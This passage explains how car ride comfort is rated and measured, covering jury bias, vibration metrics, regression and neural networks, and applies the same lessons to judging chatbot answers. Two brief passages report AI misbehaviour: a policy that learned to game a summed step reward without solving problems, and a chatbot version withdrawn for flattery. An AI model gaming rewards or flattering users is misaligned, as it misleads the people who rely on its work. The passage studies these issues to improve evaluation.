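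Ride engineers have every driver start with the same baseline car, and Guastadisegni and colleagues stress that every member of a jury should face identical test conditions. But a shared baseline can also narrow the range of drivers' ratings. In an earlier experiment, Huang and Griffin told people to call the discomfort of a reference vibration 100. Their median ratings of seven noise levels ranged from 85 to 200. When people rated the same noise levels with a similar vibration but no reference number, the medians ranged from 45 to 211. Huang and Griffin suggest that giving people a number in the instructions encourages them to place their ratings near the middle of the range.

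Quick comparisons can also make a trivial difference seem important. Van de Ponseele notes that small differences in loudness rarely matter in daily use, but people notice them easily when one recording follows another. In a test of diesel engines at idle, some recordings appeared twice, identical except for volume, and listeners rated the louder copies as more irregular. The four people who had organised the test did not make this mistake, so a trial run among colleagues would have missed the problem.

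### How BMW tested roll

In *Prediction of the Subjective Impression of Passenger Car Roll Dynamics*, Apfelbeck, Wegner and colleagues (2020) took several precautions when they studied how a car leans as the driver steers, which is closer to handling than to ride. Sixteen expert drivers at BMW rated six versions of one X5, a sport-utility vehicle. The engineers made the versions by adjusting the electronic dampers, anti-roll bars and power steering, so the badge, seats and view stayed the same. The drivers did not know which version they were driving, and the person running the test stayed out of the car.

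Each driver began with a reference version similar to the production car, then drove the other five in an order that varied by driver, and finished with the reference again. If drivers became steadily harsher during the session, their second rating of the reference would be lower than their first. Because the order varied, the increasing harshness would not always penalise the same version.

Apfelbeck and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of reference ratings, and concluded that the drivers were qualified to judge. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings rarely separated versions that were different. Comparing all 15 pairs of the six versions on seven criteria gives 105 comparisons, and only five were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% threshold. Four of the five concerned roll during quick steering and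 involved a version with altered damping, where an effect was most likely, so some are probably real. But a test that misses most differences between cars could also miss a change in the drivers. The average gap between the first and last ratings, with its margin of error, would be more informative.

The study also shows that drivers' steering affects the motion they rate. Drivers gave slow roll an average intensity of 2.4 in the reference version and 1.7 in the version with heavier steering, although both versions leaned equally for the same turn of the wheel. Apfelbeck and colleagues explain that drivers turn a heavier wheel less, which produces less roll. The ratings may have been accurate, but they reflected how the drivers steered each version as well as how the car responded.

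### What a laboratory takes away

A simulator can give everyone the same road and weather, so Guastadisegni and colleagues suggest using one to control test conditions. Recordings also let people compare cars within seconds. But both methods remove things that customers experience, and they can introduce problems of their own.

Van de Ponseele describes a listening test in which a small Italian car unexpectedly came out as one of the sportiest. The organisers had wanted short clips, so they used a recording of this car in second gear, where the engine speed rose quickly. They had also set every clip to the same average loudness, which removed one of the main clues that it was a small car. When they restored the real loudness and used the same speed range for every car, the results were as expected.

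In another test, ratings from one workstation differed from the rest. A listener finally mentioned a faint tone, which came from a disk drive.

Laboratories also make people pay unusual attention to the one thing they are rating. Putting them in a car simulator restores some context, but Van de Ponseele found that several listeners then inspected the simulator's features instead of concentrating on the sound. *Car Ride Before Entering the Lab Increases Precision in Listening Tests* describes a simpler approach. Taking people for a drive in one of the cars just before the test made their judgments more precise.

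Some judgments depend on context. Amman and Blommer (1999), in *Psychoacoustic Considerations in Vehicle Ergonomic Design*, point out that quiet, smooth engine sound helps define luxury cars, while loud, rough sound helps define some sports cars. A listener who doesn't know the type of car can't judge whether the sound suits it. Engineers choosing between two dampers should hide as much context as possible from raters, but a firm trying to predict what buyers will think needs at least some tests with the whole car, including its badge.

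### Standards change

Ratings from even a perfectly controlled test go out of date. Gil Gómez, Nybacka and Drugge note that ratings differ between drivers and places and change over time. This is why Ash questioned the region of preferred handling that Weir and DiMarco mapped in the 1970s. Their map was based on how strongly and how quickly a car turns in response to the steering wheel. Engineers can still measure both accurately, but drivers may no longer prefer the same values.

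A firm could keep one car as a permanent reference and have drivers rate it every year. If its score fell from 7 to 6, the drivers might have come to expect more, or the dampers and tyres might have worn out. A saved text answer doesn't wear out, but its facts can become outdated, so the best answers to save are ones that don't depend on the date.

### The same problems with AI answers

A person comparing two chatbot answers has to read one first. So does an AI model acting as a judge, and the order can change its preference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave AI judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%. Reversals are more likely when the answers are close, and these judges are several generations old, so developers should measure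 the effect in the judge they use.

The Bradley–Terry model can include an advantage, p, for the answer shown first:

P(A wins when shown first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + p)))

When A comes second, p changes sign. Suppose A wins 70% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second. The log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), are 0.85 and 0. Half their sum is the real gap between the answers, and half their difference is p. Both are 0.42. If everyone had seen A first, the gap would have looked twice as large.

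Swapping the order of the answers removes the average bias, but a judge who always picks the first answer would still produce a 50–50 result for every pair, however much the answers differed.

Length can bias judgments of text much as loudness can bias judgments of recordings. Wang and colleagues' reward model, for example, was much less accurate when the wrong answer was long. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect on a test where an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Compared with its own usual answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be wordy. When they used a statistical model to remove the effect of the length difference, the estimated win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

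People respond to presentation too. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. They added length, headings, bold text and lists to a Bradley–Terry model, and length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for these features moved some chatbots noticeably up or down the ranking.

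These corrections can go wrong in the same way as the loudness adjustment for the Italian car. A longer answer may contain a necessary warning, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. A correction that removes all the credit for length will lower the scores of those answers too. Developers can check for this by having careful raters compare long and short versions of an answer, first with the same content in both and then with useful extra text in the long one.

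Chatbot Arena hides the chatbots' names until after the vote, much like playing a recording without naming the car. Raters can still identify a chatbot if it names itself or has a recognisable style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that AI judges could often recognise their own writing, and that judges that recognised it better also favoured it more strongly. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible extra precaution.

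Rating a single reply is like rating a four-second vibration. A compliment that may be pleasant once becomes tiresome or misleading when it appears in every reply. After withdrawing the overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. An AI judge can read a whole conversation quickly, but it doesn't experience it as a user does over several weeks. In a live conversation, as in the BMW test, people also influence what they rate. A user who asks better follow-up questions will usually get better answers, so two chatbots' ratings may differ partly because of the people who used them.

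Raters' standards also shift as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied nine professionals as they graded AI outputs and found that the grading itself changed their criteria. An answer that impressed people in 2023 may also look ordinary to someone who has used a 2026 model. An AI judge with fixed settings doesn't get tired or used to better answers, but its standards can change suddenly if its provider updates it.

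### A protocol for collecting ratings

Developers can protect against most of these effects with four habits:

- Show each pair in both orders, preferably to different raters so that nobody recognises it. With an AI judge, run every comparison twice.
- Put the same anchor items in every batch. These are saved answers that range from poor to excellent, mixed in with the new ones and unmarked.
- Hide the names of the models, and remove any sentence in which a model identifies itself.
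- Record the conditions, including the date, the position and length of each answer, the time taken, the rater's place in the session and the chatbot the rater normally uses.

Sessions should also be short. Van de Ponseele says most listeners are tired after about 45 minutes of difficult decisions and recommends a limit of an hour and a half even when they set their own pace.

Suppose a developer has raters score an old chatbot in March and a new one in June, on a scale from 1 to 10. The old chatbot averages 6.8 and the new one 6.6, so the new one seems slightly worse. Both batches also contained four anchor answers, with these average scores (the numbers are invented):

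| Anchor | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| Fair | 5.9 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| Good | 7.1 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| Excellent | 8.4 | 7.8 | −0.6 |
| Average | 6.4 | 5.9 | −0.5 |

The anchors had not changed, so the raters in June were about half a point harsher. On the March scale, the new chatbot scores 6.6 + 0.5 = 7.1, which is 0.3 points better than the old one.

Four anchors give only a rough estimate of the drift, and more would make it more precise. The changes have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the standard error of their average is 0.12/√4, or 0.06. With so few anchors, the 95% margin is about three times that, or roughly 0.2 points. The new chatbot would still be ahead by between 0.1 and 0.5 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the two chatbots' own averages.

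Adding the same half point to every score is reasonable here because scores for the poor and excellent anchors fell by similar amounts. If only the excellent anchors' scores had fallen, the raters would have compressed the top of the scale, and the correction would have to vary with the score.

Adjusting each batch to the same average instead would erase the improvement along with the drift, because the March and June batches contained different chatbots. Apfelbeck and colleagues did something similar when they gave every driver's ratings the same mean and spread to put them on a common scale, but this worked because all the drivers had rated the same versions.

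The developer should keep the original scores too. The corrected scores show whether the new chatbot is better than the old one, but if users have also become harder to please, the original 6.6 is a better guide to how satisfied they will be in June.

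## Choosing a measurement that tracks what people feel

Once engineers have ratings they trust, they need a number, calculated from the sensor readings, that rises and falls with the ratings. A seat sensor that takes 400 readings a second in each of three directions produces 12,000 readings in a ten-second drive. To reduce these to one number, engineers have to decide how much each frequency, direction and moment should count.

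### Weighting the frequencies

People feel some vibration frequencies much more than others. To allow for this, researchers shake volunteers at one frequency at a time and find the acceleration at each frequency that causes the same discomfort (Griffin, 2007, *Discomfort from feeling vehicle vibration*). Plotted against frequency, these accelerations form a curve called an equivalent comfort contour.

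Frequency weighting inverts that curve. It multiplies the acceleration recorded at each frequency by a factor that is largest where a small acceleration causes discomfort. If 2 m/s² at one frequency feels as bad as 1 m/s² at another, the first frequency gets half the weight of the second.

The weighting for vertical vibration at the seat is highest at roughly 5 to 15 Hz. Sideways vibration needs a different weighting. According to Griffin, at 31.5 Hz it may have to be ten times as strong as vertical vibration to cause similar discomfort, while at 3.15 Hz vibration of the same strength can feel about equally bad in either direction.

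The standards apply the same weighting to gentle and violent rides, which is a simplification. Discomfort grows faster with vibration strength at low frequencies than at high ones, so the shape of the contour depends on how strong the vibration is.

### Combining directions and contact points

British Standard 6841 and the international standard ISO 2631-1 both cover 12 components of vibration: three directions of movement at each of the seat, the backrest and the floor, plus three kinds of rotation at the seat. After frequency weighting, engineers calculate the RMS of each component and multiply it by a factor for how much that component matters. They then combine the results:

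overall ride value = √(sum of the squared components)

Here is an invented example with four of the components:

| Component | Weighted RMS (m/s²) | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat, vertical | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Seat, sideways | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Backrest, forwards and backwards | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Floor, vertical | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The overall value is √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.53 m/s². The floor shakes the most, but removing its vibration would lower the overall value by only 7%. Halving the vertical vibration at the seat would lower it by 24%, because squaring makes the largest component contribute most of the sum.

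The example also shows why measuring vibration at the floor can be misleading. Seats often amplify vibration below about 10 Hz and absorb it at higher frequencies, so two cars with the same floor vibration can feel different. Engineers who measured only the floor would miss the benefit of a better seat.

### Combining moments

The remaining decision is how to combine a steady hum with an occasional jolt. The three usual metrics are RMS, root mean quad (RMQ) and vibration dose value (VDV). If a(t) is the weighted acceleration at time t and the recording lasts T seconds, they are:

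RMS = ((1/T) × ∫ a(t)² dt)^(1/2)

RMQ = ((1/T) × ∫ a(t)⁴ dt)^(1/4)

VDV = (∫ a(t)⁴ dt)^(1/4)

The symbol ∫ means adding up over the whole recording. RMS and RMQ are both kinds of average, but RMQ uses the fourth power of the acceleration, which gives strong moments much more influence. VDV also uses the fourth power but doesn't divide by the length of the recording, so it keeps growing as the ride goes on.

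Each formula rests on an assumption about how people weigh a vibration's strength against its length. Under RMS, a vibration that is twice as strong is equally bad if it lasts a quarter as long. Under the fourth-power formulas, it is equally bad only if it lasts a sixteenth as long. Griffin reports that volunteers' choices between vibrations of different strengths and lengths roughly match the fourth-power formulas.

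The two assumptions give very different results over long periods. Suppose 0.25 m/s² is acceptable for 24 hours. By the RMS rule, 73 m/s² would then be acceptable for one second, which is more than seven times the acceleration of gravity and would be dangerous. The fourth-power rule gives 4.3 m/s². But Griffin calls VDV a pragmatic solution and doesn't claim that it describes how perception works. Most of the experiments behind it used short vibrations, because long ones are slow and expensive to test.

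### Two rides with the same RMS

Ride A has a constant weighted acceleration of 0.5 m/s² for 10 seconds. Ride B is smoother, at 0.3 m/s², for 9.9 seconds, but has a jolt of 4 m/s² that lasts a tenth of a second. (Real vibration swings back and forth, but constant values keep the sums simple.) For ride B:

RMS = √((0.3² × 9.9 + 4² × 0.1) / 10) = √0.249 ≈ 0.50 m/s²

RMQ = ((0.3⁴ × 9.9 + 4⁴ × 0.1) / 10)^(1/4) = 2.57^(1/4) ≈ 1.27 m/s²

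Ride A scores 0.50 on both metrics. The two rides are equally good by RMS, but ride B is about two and a half times as bad by RMQ. The jolt contributes 64% of the sum of squares in RMS and 99.7% of the sum of fourth powers in RMQ.

Engineers use the crest factor, which is the highest weighted acceleration divided by the weighted RMS, to decide whether RMS is adequate. Ride B's crest factor is 4/0.50, or about 8. That is above the limit of 6 that Guastadisegni and colleagues use for RMS, but below the limit of 9 in ISO 2631-1.

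Two other checks suggest that RMS is inadequate for ride B. ISO 2631-1 also divides the RMS of the worst single second by the RMS of the whole recording, and advises reporting both values when the ratio is 1.5 or more. Ride B's worst second has an RMS of about 1.30, which gives a ratio of 2.6. SAE International's J2834 recommends RMQ when it is more than 1.5 times the RMS, and ride B's RMQ is 2.5 times its RMS.

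The crest factor also depends on when the engineer stops recording. In the last column of this table, ride B includes another 50 seconds of smooth road, at 0.3 m/s².

| Metric | Ride A | Ride B | Ride B plus 50 smooth seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS (m/s²) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| RMQ (m/s²) | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| VDV (m/s^1.75) | 0.89 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| Crest factor | 1.0 | 8.0 | 11.7 |

The jolt is the same in both recordings, but the longer one has a crest factor above both limits. Its RMS and RMQ are lower, as if the jolt mattered less. Its VDV is almost unchanged, which is why Griffin prefers VDV for roads with potholes and joints. An engineer can also combine the VDVs of separate events by taking the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers, which makes 16 identical potholes twice as bad as one.

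Measuring only the worst second would be a poor substitute, because the result would be the same for a drive with one pothole as for a drive with 16 if the potholes were more than a second apart.

A single false spike from a loose cable can dominate the VDV, so engineers need to look at the recording before they trust a high value.

### Which metrics matched the ratings

A sensible formula can still predict ratings badly, so researchers have compared metrics with what passengers reported. For *Automobile Ride Quality Experiments Correlated to ISO-Weighted Criteria*, a 1970s study, Healey, Young and Smith drove 36 people in a Buick Century over roads near Austin, Texas, always at 80 km/h. At least 12 people rated each stretch of road from 1, the worst ride they could think of, to 5, the best. The researchers measured vibration on separate runs, with a sensor on the car's body beneath the driver's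 seat.

The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the average ratings of 15 stretches, ignoring the sign.

| Direction | Unweighted RMS | Frequency-weighted RMS |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Sideways | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Both combined | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Weighted vertical RMS explained the most variation in the average ratings, at about 90%. The unweighted version explained 86%, and with only 15 stretches of road, that gap could easily be chance. The two metrics also correlated with each other at above 0.9, so the experiment had little power to separate them.

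Adding sideways vibration to vertical vibration made the predictions slightly worse, although the paper's conclusions describe it as a slight improvement. On one smooth four-lane highway, for example, the car shook about as much sideways as vertically, yet passengers rated the road 4.31 out of 5.

*The Prediction of Passenger Riding Comfort From Acceleration Data*, a larger study of 78 passengers and 18 stretches of road, tested several kinds of frequency weighting. It also found an excellent correlation between ratings and simple RMS acceleration, measured at either the floor or the seat.

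The results for trucks were very different. Norsworthy (1985), in *The Correlation of Objective Ride Measures to Subjective Jury Evaluations*, compared 12 metrics with jury ratings in 56 tests of heavy trucks whose cabs sit above the engine. The unweighted RMS of forwards-and-backwards vibration had the second-highest correlation with the ratings, close behind the best metric. Weighting it by the ISO curve made the correlation significantly lower. No measure of vertical vibration alone correlated significantly with the ratings, weighted or not. With 56 tests, a correlation of about 0.26 would normally count as significant, so any relationship between vertical vibration and the ratings must have been weak.

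The shape of these trucks probably explains much of the difference. The driver sits high above the road, so the cab swings forwards and backwards when the truck pitches. An engineer who copied the best metric from the Buick study would have measured the wrong direction. It is safer to measure every direction first, then drop those that turn out not to matter for that type of vehicle.

*Performance of ISO2631 and BS6841 Comfort Criteria for Evaluating Automobile Road Vibrations* (Giacomin and Hacaambwa, 2001) also studied forwards-and-backwards vibration, but found that frequency weighting helped. Thirty people on a rigid seat compared pairs of 15-second recordings from a small car. Weighted metrics matched their judgments better than unweighted ones, most clearly for VDV.

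Their design made this result more likely for RMS. They scaled recordings from three surfaces to two RMS levels each, 0.6 and 1.2 m/s². If they did the scaling before the weighting, unweighted RMS had only two values for the six recordings and could not distinguish the surfaces. The two studies used different vehicles, seats and versions of the ISO standard, so they don't settle whether weighting helps in general. Giacomin and Hacaambwa's preliminary results also suggest that the standard methods overestimate discomfort when vibration is weak, which could happen if a single weighting doesn't suit every strength of vibration.

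None of these studies shows that a fourth-power metric predicts ratings of ordinary roads better than RMS does. The case for RMQ and VDV comes mainly from the laboratory experiments on duration and from their better handling of jolts. Some evidence does suggest that changes in vibration over time matter. HBK, a maker of measuring equipment, worked with Toyota on a case where expert raters could tell four seats apart but no measurement of vibration level reliably confirmed the difference. A metric that combined the vibration's energy with how much it varied over time explained the ratings better than energy alone. HBK gives no figures for the improvement, and it sells products for this kind of testing.

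### How much to trust a winning metric

A worse metric can correlate better with people's ratings by chance. Strong (1985), in *Statistical Methods for Evaluating Truck Ride Quality Measures*, simulated how often engineers would choose the wrong truck metric by picking the one with the higher correlation. For a rough estimate of the risk, suppose one metric's true correlation with the ratings is 0.85 and another's is 0.80. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the worse metric will show the higher correlation about 35% of the time with 15 rides and 21% of the time with 56. Testing both metrics on the same rides reduces the risk, because errors in the jury's ratings affect both correlations.

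The size of a correlation matters even with a very large jury. Mansfield and Whiting-Lewis had 1,203 drivers rate comfort from 1 to 7, and used both weighted RMS and VDV. Guastadisegni and colleagues do not report which measure predicted the ratings better. With that many individual ratings, a correlation of only 0.06 would be statistically significant, although it would explain less than half a percent of the variation.

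A high correlation may also depend on comparing very different rides. Healey and colleagues chose roads that ranged from rough to smooth, but an engineer choosing between two dampers is comparing similar rides. If the vibration varied only a third as much and the errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.93 would fall to about 0.64. Similarly, *Relating subjective ride quality ratings to objective measures* (Bridgelall, 2022) found that regular bus riders consistently told the roughest and smoothest rides apart, but not the ones in between.

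A metric built to match human ratings can be more useful than the raters themselves when differences are small. Griffin notes that raters usually can't detect a 5% or 10% reduction in vibration, but sensors can. Three successive 10% reductions lower vibration by 27%, but an engineer who kept only the changes that drivers noticed might reject all three.

Drivers, on the other hand, notice problems that nobody thought to measure. Griffin therefore recommends good measurement supplemented by expert judgment.

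### Averages and serious faults in AI answers

The problem with ride B's RMS also affects rubrics that average their criteria, where minor virtues can outweigh a dangerous error. The same can happen when a reward model scores each step of a solution. This invented example compares two ten-step solutions to a maths problem, where each step's score is the estimated probability that it is correct:

| Way of combining the steps | Ten steps at 0.91 | Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.19 |
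|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Product | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Lowest step | 0.91 | 0.19 |

Averaging the step scores hides the step that is probably wrong. The product of the scores is a little like VDV, because every doubtful step lowers it and long solutions tend to score lower. The lowest score is like the worst second of a ride, because it doesn't depend on how many other steps are doubtful.

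*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model to score each step of a solution to a maths problem, then multiplied the step scores to get a score for the whole solution. When used to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. Using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference.

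The choice seems to matter more when a policy trains on the score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared training on the sum of the rewards for future steps with training on the lowest of those rewards. With the sum, the policy learned to produce steps that earned high rewards without solving the problem, and training collapsed early. With the lowest reward, the policy reasoned about as well as one trained on checked final answers, in 30% of the training steps. One likely reason is that adding high-scoring steps can raise the sum but not the minimum.

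Developers can design a rubric so that failing any of a few critical criteria cancels the reward from all the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes such a system. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups its criteria, and Franzone and colleagues use a fixed order of priority. Both methods also stop minor merits from compensating for a major fault.

Strict rules magnify the judge's mistakes, much as VDV magnifies a false spike from a sensor. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria, but the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one. Averaging the criteria would lower the answer's expected score only slightly, from 1 to 0.95, but a rule that requires all ten would reject it 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Developers should therefore save vetoes for serious faults that they can check reliably, such as a wrong dose or code that doesn't run, and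 average the other criteria.

### Why text has no frequency weighting

Ride engineers can take their weightings from decades of experiments on the human body. These are imperfect but apply reasonably well to people in any car. Nobody seems to have found comparable weightings for text, and the importance of a fault depends heavily on where it occurs. For example, a wrong number that may be harmless in a poem could kill a patient if it appeared in a prescription.

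The power in the formula is just as uncertain. Suppose raters grade the faults in ten parts of an answer from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). One answer has a fault of 1 in every part, and another has a single fault of 5.

| Formula | Ten faults of 1 | One fault of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| RMS | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| RMQ | 1.00 | 2.81 |

The second answer is better by the average and worse by the other two formulas. Ride researchers had a reason to use the fourth power, based on volunteers' judgments, but a developer who uses it for text is only choosing how heavily to penalize large faults.

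Developers could run a similar experiment for one type of answer by showing raters an answer with one serious fault and another with several small ones, then adding small faults until the raters were evenly split on which was worse. For a fault of tone, such as an insulting remark in a polite letter, this would give a reasonable estimate of how much the fault should count. The result might not apply to other kinds of writing, so developers would need to repeat the experiment for each.

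The method would work badly for factual errors. If raters missed a wrong dose, for example, their ratings would make it seem harmless. The penalty for such an error should depend on the harm it could do.

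## Fitting the model and testing it on new cases

After choosing their metrics, engineers fit a formula that predicts ratings from them. A close fit is easy to get because the fitting procedure adjusts the formula to match the ratings it is given. Predicting ratings that were not used in the fitting is harder, and few of the car studies below report how well their formulas did this.

### Several metrics at once

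When more than one motion affects a rating, engineers can extend the straight line to several metrics, which is called multiple regression:

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each b is the change in the predicted rating when its metric rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula explains. Guastadisegni and colleagues note that researchers in the field consider only fits with an R² of at least 0.6. Leaving out the weaker fits makes the strong ones look more typical than they are.

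Strongly correlated metrics make the coefficients unreliable. If a car that pitches more also shakes the seat more, the data can hardly show which of the two the driver disliked. In the invented example below, pitch and seat acceleration correlate at 0.95, and two juries give nearly the same ratings. All variables are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation of the ratings with pitch and with seat acceleration | Coefficients from ordinary regression | Coefficients from ridge regression |
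|---|---|---|
| First jury: −0.80 and −0.70 | −1.38 and +0.62 | −0.55 and −0.15 |
| Second jury: −0.75 and −0.75 | −0.38 and −0.38 | −0.35 and −0.35 |

For the first jury, ordinary regression gives seat acceleration a positive coefficient, as if people liked being shaken. Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large coefficients. It minimises:

average squared error + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²)

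The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.2 in the table. Both coefficients are now negative, and they differ less between the juries. But the penalty also shrinks real effects.

In *Vehicle Handling Assessment Using a Combined Subjective-Objective Approach* (1998), Crolla, Chen and colleagues used ridge regression on the Leeds/MIRA handling data to choose among 46 metrics. A ridge plot shows how each coefficient changes as the penalty grows, and analysts usually distrust a metric whose coefficient collapses or changes sign. The researchers then fitted the final formulas by ordinary least squares. The formulas explained 70% to 90% of the variation in drivers' ratings, and each was statistically significant at the 95% level. The researchers mention two vehicles in their abstract, while Ash describes one prototype in 16 configurations. The second vehicle may be the reference car.

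### Forty-six metrics and 16 configurations

Chance could explain a good part of those percentages. At the 5% level, about one in 20 unrelated metrics will look significant. Testing all 46 metrics against one question would produce 2.3 false findings on average (46 × 0.05). For 49 questions and eight drivers, that comes to 18,032 tests and about 900 false findings.

With 16 configurations, a correlation needs to reach only about 0.5 to pass the test. If all 46 metrics were unrelated to the ratings and to each other, the best of them would typically correlate with the ratings at about 0.6. Real metrics overlap, so there are fewer independent chances of a match, but when one metric matches by luck, others nearly identical to it will match too.

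Combining metrics raises the fit further. When k unrelated metrics go into a regression on n configurations, the average R² is:

average R² = k / (n − 1)

With 16 configurations, five metrics unrelated to the ratings would explain 33% of the variation on average, ten would explain 67%, and fifteen would fit every rating exactly. These figures assume the metrics are picked at random. The best five or ten from a list of 46 would explain more. A significance test on the final formula also overstates its significance if it doesn't correct for this search.

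Chen's finding that some metrics had consistent effects across drivers is more convincing. If a metric had no real effect and the drivers' errors were independent, all eight drivers would show an effect in the same direction less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸). But an effect that is consistent across drivers might not appear in a different car.

### What four points can prove

Guastadisegni and colleagues reproduce straight-line fits from the road test by Ghanwat and colleagues. The fits have an R² above 0.9, but they cover only two vehicles, each empty and loaded. The abstract of the road test paper, *Ride and Comfort Measurements*, doesn't give the number of data points and reports a correlation of 85% to 90%. If this is the correlation coefficient, R² would be only 0.72 to 0.81, so the abstract may cover more results than the plots.

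An R² of 0.9 means a correlation of about 0.95, ignoring the sign. If each plot has four points, one for each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to almost 1. The interval includes zero, so the data can't rule out that the metric and the ratings are unrelated.

Trying several metrics makes this worse. If engineers tried ten unrelated metrics, each with about a 5% chance of fitting this well, at least one would do so about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The method in *Ride and Comfort Measurements* also selects a frequency range for each attribute. That is sensible if engineers fix the range beforehand, but trying several ranges and keeping the best would add more uncounted attempts.

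Four points from two vehicles are also less informative than four points from four vehicles. If one vehicle has a harsher ride, a noisier engine and a worse seat, any metric that differs between the two will line up with the ratings. Four points can show that an idea is worth testing on more cars, but they can't establish a formula for predicting a new car's ratings.

### Neural networks

A neural network can fit relationships that bend. Each unit in its hidden layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total, z, through an S-shaped curve such as:

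σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The network then combines the results from all the units into a prediction, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Letting the model fit a curve matters most when drivers prefer a middle value. Nybacka and colleagues report a preferred range of 1.2 to 1.7 newton metres for steering friction, and a straight line can't peak in the middle of a range. For ride, less shaking is nearly always better, so a straight line sacrifices less accuracy. An engineer can also fit a curve with ordinary regression by including a squared term, which adds only one coefficient.

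Moon and colleagues found that a network was more accurate and more robust than multiple regression at predicting the public's ratings at the winter driving school. Their abstract doesn't report the number of drivers or vehicles, or the error for vehicles left out of the fitting. A more flexible model will usually fit its own training data better, so the comparison is most informative if both models were tested on new vehicles.

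In *Accurate ride comfort estimation combining accelerometer measurements, anthropometric data and neural networks* (Cieslak, Kanarachos and colleagues, 2020), ten people rated the ride comfort of one Ford Fiesta on five stretches of road. A neural network predicted each person's rating from the vibration and from body measurements such as sitting height and hip breadth. The best version's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.95, although some were off by 15% to 20%.

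The paper describes all 150 samples as training data and reports no separate test. Ten people on five roads make only 50 different combinations, which the researchers recorded three times each. The best network had 19 inputs, 34 hidden units and one output, giving it 715 adjustable numbers, far more than the samples could determine. The researchers tried every hidden-layer size from 15 to 40 and trained each network 30 times, so they picked the best from hundreds of results. They added random noise to the weights to discourage overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data, but they would need new data to show whether this worked.

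Another problem is that the ten people differed in size, so a network could use sitting height to recognise a generous rater. The network was highly sensitive to sitting height. Height may affect how vibration feels, but ten people are too few to separate that effect from the raters' individual habits.

In a related study, *Applicability of modern correlation tools for ride comfort evaluation and estimation*, Cieslak, Kanarachos and colleagues (2019) collected ratings from 22 people, trained a network on the ratings from 16 of them and used it to predict the ratings of the other six. The errors were within 10% on all five roads. The study's headline correlation of 0.91 is for the trained network before this test.

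The new people rode in the same car on the same roads, so a table of average ratings might have predicted their scores almost as well as the network did. The five roads averaged 7.7, 6.4, 5.7, 5.4 and 5.2 across all 22 people. The researchers could have compared the network's errors with those from a table based on the 16 training participants to show that it had learned something about vibration. For the three lowest-rated roads, an error of 10% is roughly half a point, which is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of their averages.

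Cieslak's doctoral thesis, *Towards accurate ride comfort evaluation using biometric measurements and neural networks*, describes two field studies, with 10 and 12 participants, and reports a correlation of 0.924. The three publications probably cover the same 22 people, so they should not count as three independent successes.

### A map of similar cars

Gil Gómez and colleagues instead used two networks to predict steering feel. The first arranges cars on a flat map without using the ratings, placing cars with similar measurements close together. The researchers started with 27 metrics and cut them to 17 because some overlapped. Cars from the same maker or class tended to end up near one another. The second network then adds the ratings as a surface over the map.

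The second network is a general regression neural network, which in its standard form predicts a weighted average of the known cars' ratings. For example, each weight could be exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the known car. If two cars at distance 1 are rated 7 and 8, and a car at distance 3 is rated 4, the weights are about 0.61, 0.61 and 0.01, so the prediction is about 7.5.

An engineer can see which cars produced the prediction and read the word clouds of drivers' comments beside them. Nybacka and colleagues also point out that the first layer's measurements stay valid when drivers' preferences change, so a company can keep adding cars to the map for years.

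For an unfamiliar car, the method can still give a number that looks reliable. If the three known cars were at distances of 5, 5 and 7 instead, the prediction would still be about 7.5. Engineers should therefore check how far a new car's measurements are from those of its neighbours before using the prediction.

The published accounts of the map don't give the number of cars used to fit it or its error on cars left out of the fitting. A related study, *Links between subjective assessments and objective metrics for steering* (2014), used 12 expert drivers and more than 20 vehicles from four classes. That is a broad range of vehicles for this field, but a small sample for 17 metrics.

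### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect metric can't match imperfect ratings exactly. Suppose each rating, y, is the sum of the car's true score, t, and a random error, e:

y = t + e

Here the true score means the average that the jury would approach if it rated the car again and again. Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of t / (variance of t + variance of e)

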